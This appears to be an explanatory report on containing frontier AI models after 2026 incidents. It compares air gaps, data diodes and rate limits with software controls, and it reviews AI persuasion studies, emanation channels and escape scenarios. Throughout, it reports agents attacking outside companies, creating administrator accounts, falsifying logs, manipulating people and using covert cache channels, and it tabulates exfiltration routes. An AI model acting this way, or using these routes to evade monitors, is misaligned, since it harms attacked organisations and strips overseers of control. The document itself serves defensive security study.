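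The blogger thezvi argued in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the emphasis on isolation is misplaced. The post says the important failure was one of alignment, because the models did things their developers would not have wanted. On this view, a model that attacks a real company when it finds an open connection has already failed, and better isolation only hides the problem. Some of the evidence favours working on behaviour. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products.

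A hundredfold reduction is valuable but doesn't replace a barrier when there are tens of thousands of agents. The same reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to seven, and the first break-in needed only one. People can still study the model's behaviour behind an air gap, because an agent that tries to reach a company from an air-gapped machine reveals the same intention without harming anyone.

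The records of such attempts have to be reliable, however, so an isolated test needs a log that the agents can't reach. The July agents tried to disguise what they had done, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. The two findings may concern different records.

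People are also a way across the gap. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during a test that AISI had permitted. An agent on an isolated machine could try the same on whoever reads its output.

### OpenAI goes offline in October

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the September incident. It now trains them without internet access, under arrangements it explained on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company intends to keep this policy until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online.

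The agents practise instead in what OpenAI calls an offline world, which includes a stored and indexed copy of web pages. They can learn to search and read there without sending anything to a real website. But the stored pages go out of date and can't respond as a live service would. The September agent tried other routes after its search tool returned irrelevant results, so a poor copy of the web may also make agents more likely to look for a way out.

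This is much closer to what Sidhu asked for, but it is not a physical air gap. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* lists restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring as the layers of protection, but not physical disconnection from the network.

After July, OpenAI closed many connections but kept some for services that handled performance measurements, logs and identity checks on users and programs. It then set teams of AI agents to attack the environment. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", as Business Standard quotes the company, which gave them limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

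Hardware could replace some of these connections. Measurements and logs only have to travel outwards, so a slow data diode could carry them without giving an agent any way to receive a reply. A diode would have stopped the September agent from receiving a chatbot's answers. Identity checks need traffic in both directions, so the service that performs them would have to move inside the isolated network.

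In one of OpenAI's experiments, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the speed of a processor's cache, with no network connection or shared files. Running the agents on separate processors would prevent this, but an air gap around the whole building would not. Guillotine uses the same principle to keep an AI apart from its supervisor.

OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses it found, tightened its network rules and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's statement that its testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a route that is difficult to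 exploit or that sets off an alarm. In September, an agent stayed connected for two and a half hours after an alarm sounded. In that time, an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry five full 16-bit copies of the trillion-parameter model, while a link limited by hardware to 1 megabit per second could carry about 1.1 gigabytes.

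## Where physical measures are weaker than software, and where stronger

OpenAI's offline training environment still depends on software, and the hardware a company would add to it depends on which routes the company wants to close. The table compares four physical measures with three kinds of software control. "Stops" means that no usable copy can leave by that route while the measure is in place, "slows" means that copying takes longer or fails more often, and "misses" means that the measure has no useful effect. An asterisk marks protection that an AI system or a thief could remove by gaining administrator rights on the machines that enforce it. Encryption here means encrypting weights in storage and in transit, with the key kept elsewhere.

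| Way out | Media destruction | Absent ports | Air gap | Hardware rate limit | Encryption of weights | Access permissions | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network link | Misses | Misses | Stops | Slows | Stops* | Stops* | Slows* |
| Portable drive plugged into a server | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Stops* | Stops* | Slows* |
| Drive pulled out of a server | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops* | Misses | Slows* |
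| Discarded or failed drive | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops* | Misses | Misses |
| Data hidden in ordinary answers | Misses | Misses | Slows | Slows | Misses | Stops* | Slows* |
| Radio, light, sound and heat | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Slows* | Misses |
| Drive that staff ship on a false order | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops* | Misses | Slows* |

The physical measures have an effect in only six of their 28 entries, because each closes just one or two routes. The software controls have an effect in 14 of their 21 entries, but all 14 have an asterisk.

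Access permissions don't protect a drive that someone has removed from a server, because the server's operating system enforces them. If a thief connects the drive to another computer, that computer's operating system can ignore the permissions. Encryption still protects the data as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

Encryption does not protect a running model, which needs readable weights, or a backup whose key leaks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an attacker who copies encrypted weights from a backup service and then needs to steal only a short key from the main server. A company that guards its main data centre closely but its backups loosely is therefore still poorly protected.

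Newer hardware narrows this gap. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a key service releases the decryption key only after verifying that a machine is running approved software in a protected area of the processor. NVIDIA says the design does not cover flaws in the application itself. An AI system that exploited such a flaw would already be inside the protected area, and the key would already have arrived.

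An air gap slows the leaking of data hidden in a model's answers but doesn't stop it, because people still carry results out, though less often and in smaller amounts. Removing ports doesn't prevent staff from following a false order to ship the weights, because a company that ships weights needs at least one machine that can write them to a drive. Access permissions don't prevent this either, because the staff who carry out the order are authorised to do so.

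### Weaknesses of physical measures

Physical measures restrict how much data can move and where, but a program or a person still has to decide which data is allowed. A hardware limit of 1 megabit per second lets out up to 10.8 gigabytes a day, whether the data is answers or pieces of the model. Removing a port blocks useful firmware updates as well as stolen files.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes the gateway for removing hidden signals, says that trying to block every leaked bit is probably futile. The remaining danger is that a cluster does forbidden work internally and signals only a short result. For example, it could fail to answer certain questions and falsely report a hardware fault, so that each report carried a little information. A rate limit doesn't prevent that, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were calculating.

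Physical measures also leave no record of an attempt unless people keep one. If an AI system searches for a USB port on a server that has none, it can't copy data out that way, but the company may never find out that it tried. Such an attempt is some of the best evidence a company could get about a model's behaviour. The program that blocked drives on the US military's secret network reported every attempt to write to them, which is a reason to run such a program even on servers without ports. A company could also give the server a fake drive that stores nothing and raises an alarm when something writes to it.

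Physical measures also slow repairs and research. An administrator can enable a port in software for a ten-minute repair and then disable it, but if the port has been physically removed, a technician has to replace a part or take the machine away. Changing a physical limit on outgoing data may mean fitting a new transmitter at every boundary, while changing a software limit means editing one line. Thiergart said in May 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubted that companies could get their engineers to move to remote data centres, since few of them want to live in the desert.

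The inconvenience of physical measures weakens security indirectly, because people who find a rule unworkable ask for exceptions. US commanders in Iraq left disc drives enabled so that troops could work faster, and Chelsea Manning used one to copy classified files.

### Persuading guards and technicians

Physical measures also depend on the staff who could undo them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems persuade people, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, registered their plans before collecting the data.

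In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only the change beyond that group's.

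| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of these people had a good reason to try hard, because the four best in every group except the random one won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

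Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

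The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers asked participants again in September, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

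The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is fairly weak evidence about guards and technicians. Its participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, and none were asked to break a security rule. They lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and at most £1 in the donation test. A technician who connects an isolated server to the internet knowingly breaks a rule and may lose their job. Technicians also have little reason to spend 14 minutes chatting with the system they have come to repair.

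The fading of the effect is not very reassuring, because a technician only has to believe an argument long enough to plug in a cable. An AI system might not need an argument. A false work order to connect a cable to socket 14 works because it looks routine, and the study did not test that kind of deception.

The results apply more directly to researchers who talk to a model all day and to staff who review its reports. These people read long answers full of factual claims, which is where the AI did best. A company could limit the length and speed of messages to them, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached world-class debater. It would be safer if staff who talk to the model had no access to the server room, and staff with access took no instructions from the model.

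Software controls depend on people too, and an administrator whom an AI has persuaded can undo them faster than anyone can refit a cable.

### Radio, light, sound and heat

An air gap removes the cables, but the computers still give off signals that a program can vary to carry data. In *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023) reviewed experiments with radio waves, magnetic fields, light, sound, vibration, heat and the current in power lines. *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists the maximum speeds from earlier experiments and adds its own. The fastest was about two million times as fast as the slowest, but all were very slow compared with a network.

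At the highest rate for radio signals in the two works, sending a terabyte would take:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 4,800 bits per second = 1.67 billion seconds, or about 53 years

| Signal | Highest rate listed | Time for 1 TB | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 114 million years | 32 hours |
| Vibration | 0.5 bits per second | 507,000 years | 9 minutes |
| Power line | 10 bits per second | 25,000 years | 26 seconds |
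| Sound | Under 100 bits per second | Over 2,500 years | About 3 seconds |
| Light from a drive's indicator lamp | 4,000 bits per second | 63 years | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Radio | 4,800 bits per second | 53 years | Under 0.1 seconds |

The slowest rate of all, one bit per hour for heat, would stretch the transfer of a terabyte to more than 900 million years. (A camera filming a whole screen would be much faster than any of these, but servers rarely have screens.)

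Real conditions would probably be worse for the attacker. Park and colleagues assume that a malicious program is already running on the isolated computer, that a receiver is close enough and that nothing interferes. The heat signals worked across 40 centimetres and most of the radio signals across a few metres. Light reached tens of metres, but only with a clear line of sight. Low-frequency magnetic signals can pass through the metal shielding that blocks radio, though in the surveyed experiments they reached no more than 1.5 metres.

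These are old measurements, mostly from office computers, so a modern data centre might leak data faster. If someone improved the radio rate a hundredfold, sending a terabyte would still take about six months. A thousand servers that each sent a different part of the terabyte at the original rate could in theory finish in 19 days. But someone would have to place receivers within a few metres of the servers and separate a thousand overlapping signals, in a room that bans phones and radios.

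Emanations are therefore a minor risk for large models and a serious one for encryption keys. A company with limited money for shielding should first shield the machines that hold the keys.

### How software controls fail, and what they do better

Configuration errors, like the one that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, are the simplest weakness of software controls. They are easy to miss because a misconfigured network looks the same from outside as a correctly configured one.

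Capable AI systems can also find flaws that nobody knew about. In May 2025, Thiergart mentioned that someone had recently used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Containers on the same Linux machine normally share its kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can expose them all. By July 2026, agents were finding and using such flaws in other software without human direction. According to Alspach, the agents' attack compromised four services.

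Several software controls may also fail together. Suppose a company protects its weights with file permissions, a firewall and a monitoring program, and an attacker has a 1-in-100 chance of defeating each. If the three fail independently, the chance of defeating them all is 1 in a million. But if one administrator account can change all three, and the attacker has a 1-in-100 chance of taking over that account, the chance of defeating them all is about 1 in 100, so the extra controls add almost no protection against this attacker.

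Human attackers have done this in large attacks. Michael Vallas of Goldilock Secure, which sells hardware for disconnecting networks, cites NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017, and the SolarWinds spying campaign discovered in 2020. He says the attackers in both cases obtained valid login details, gained higher privileges and then rewrote or disabled the controls meant to stop them. OpenAI's agents did part of this in July when they read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Giving different people control of permissions, keys and logs makes such a failure less likely but also makes the system harder to run.

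Most security programs run on the operating system and can't detect much of what happens beneath it, which leaves another gap in monitoring. Garland (2026) says in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attack on AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result, but the claim fits what researchers already know about programs hidden in firmware.

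Software controls can do several things that hardware can't. A program can read an outgoing file and compare it with the weights. It can also check the model's answers for hidden data, for instance by putting the same question to a trusted copy and testing whether it could plausibly have produced the same answer. This catches some leaks far too small for a rate limit to stop.

Software also records who opened which file and when, which investigators need after an incident, and it can withdraw access quickly. Once OpenAI knew about the administrator accounts its agents had created, staff could delete them from a keyboard. If the agents had instead persuaded someone to hand over 22 metal keys, the company would have had to find the keys or change the locks.

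Programmers can often fix a flawed software control on thousands of machines within hours, whereas a flaw in a chip may last until the company replaces it. But a faulty firewall rule can spread just as quickly and reach every machine before anyone notices, while a technician who connects the wrong cable usually exposes only one machine or room.

### Testing the case for hardware

Vallas argues that "software can attack software". Software controls are themselves code, and AI systems are becoming very good at attacking code, so he says defenders need barriers that an AI system can't see or manipulate. He concludes that companies testing AI models should contain them physically.

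The 2026 incidents support the argument's claim about software, but its premise that hardware barriers involve no code or people is weak. A hardware write blocker runs firmware. A data diode's fibre contains no code, but the computers at both ends run programs that pack and unpack the data. Even a missing port depends on people, because someone could install one.

The same problem affects Vallas's proposal to cut off critical systems physically "the moment compromise is detected", because a program normally does the detecting. Vallas warns that once attackers are inside a network, everything the defenders see could be fake. If so, the attackers could also deceive the detection program, and the systems would stay connected. A permanent air gap avoids this problem because nobody has to decide when to disconnect. Vallas accepts that organisations still need software to detect attacks and divide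 up their networks.

Data diodes, which are one-way links, would have blocked the agents' route to the internet in July's attack. That route ran through a two-way software proxy. With a diode in its place, packages could have come in but the agents could have sent nothing back. Diodes around the outside, like an air gap, would not have stopped what the agents did within OpenAI's own network, although OPSWAT, a company that sells diodes, claims that a design based on them would have blocked the attack "at every stage".

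A barrier is reliable against an AI system if no command the system can issue will change it. This depends on how the barrier is connected, and using hardware does not guarantee it. For example, an AI system that has the administrators' passwords can reconfigure a network switch that they control remotely. But if a logging program runs on a separate computer and receives its data through a data diode, the AI system can't log in to that computer and erase the records, even though the program is software. The AI system can still send false entries or malformed data through the diode, so the program has to be simple and well tested.

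Attackers can use people to get around barriers that no command can change. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* describes attackers leaving infected USB sticks near a facility for curious or helpful employees to plug in. Such sticks have also carried malicious programs onto the International Space Station. The attacker gets no immediate feedback through the air gap, so the program can only carry out a plan made in advance. An AI system already inside, however, can see the result of each attempt and try something else.

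Imperfect air gaps still seem to help. South Korea began separating its government's internal networks from the internet in 2008 and had extended the policy to banks by 2015. According to a survey by Park and colleagues, the government and financial authorities reported that security incidents fell significantly after the rules came in. The survey gives no figures, and the authorities were assessing their own policy. Hackers still got into the defence ministry in 2016. This is modest evidence that air gaps reduce attacks from outside, but we can infer little from it about an attacker that starts inside.

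### Whether containment can last

Thiergart supports strong containment but sees it only as a way to buy time, by stopping a model from immediately copying itself out or taking control of its data centre.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable system would escape before the delay did any good. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it could succeed. On this account, by the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. The piece also argues that companies would not act on the warnings they did get, because switching off a model costs them revenue and they can always find a reason to dismiss an incident.

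The claim about companies is now partly out of date. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew one model from use and paused training of its most capable models after its agents got out. But it resumed training 11 days later, which suggests that there is real pressure to continue.

A system that could make smaller copies of itself would be a more serious threat to physical containment. Greater intelligence does not make a fixed transmitter faster, so sending a terabyte at 1 megabit per second would still take 93 days. But if the system could build a useful successor of 1 gigabyte, it could send it in just over two hours. Lowering the limit to 10 kilobits per second would extend this to nine days but leave little capacity for ordinary answers.

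Nobody knows how small a dangerous model could be. Today's small models are far less capable than the largest ones, but developers keep making models of a given size more capable. A limit that gives people three months now may therefore give them much less in a few years, even if the hardware doesn't change.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would notice in time. The agents of July 2026 were far from stealthy, and set off an alarm two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Against systems like these, even a few days' delay is valuable if staff act on the alarms. A system that behaved well until it was ready to copy itself out might not set off any alarm. Containment would still delay it, but people would have to use the time to examine a model that seemed safe.
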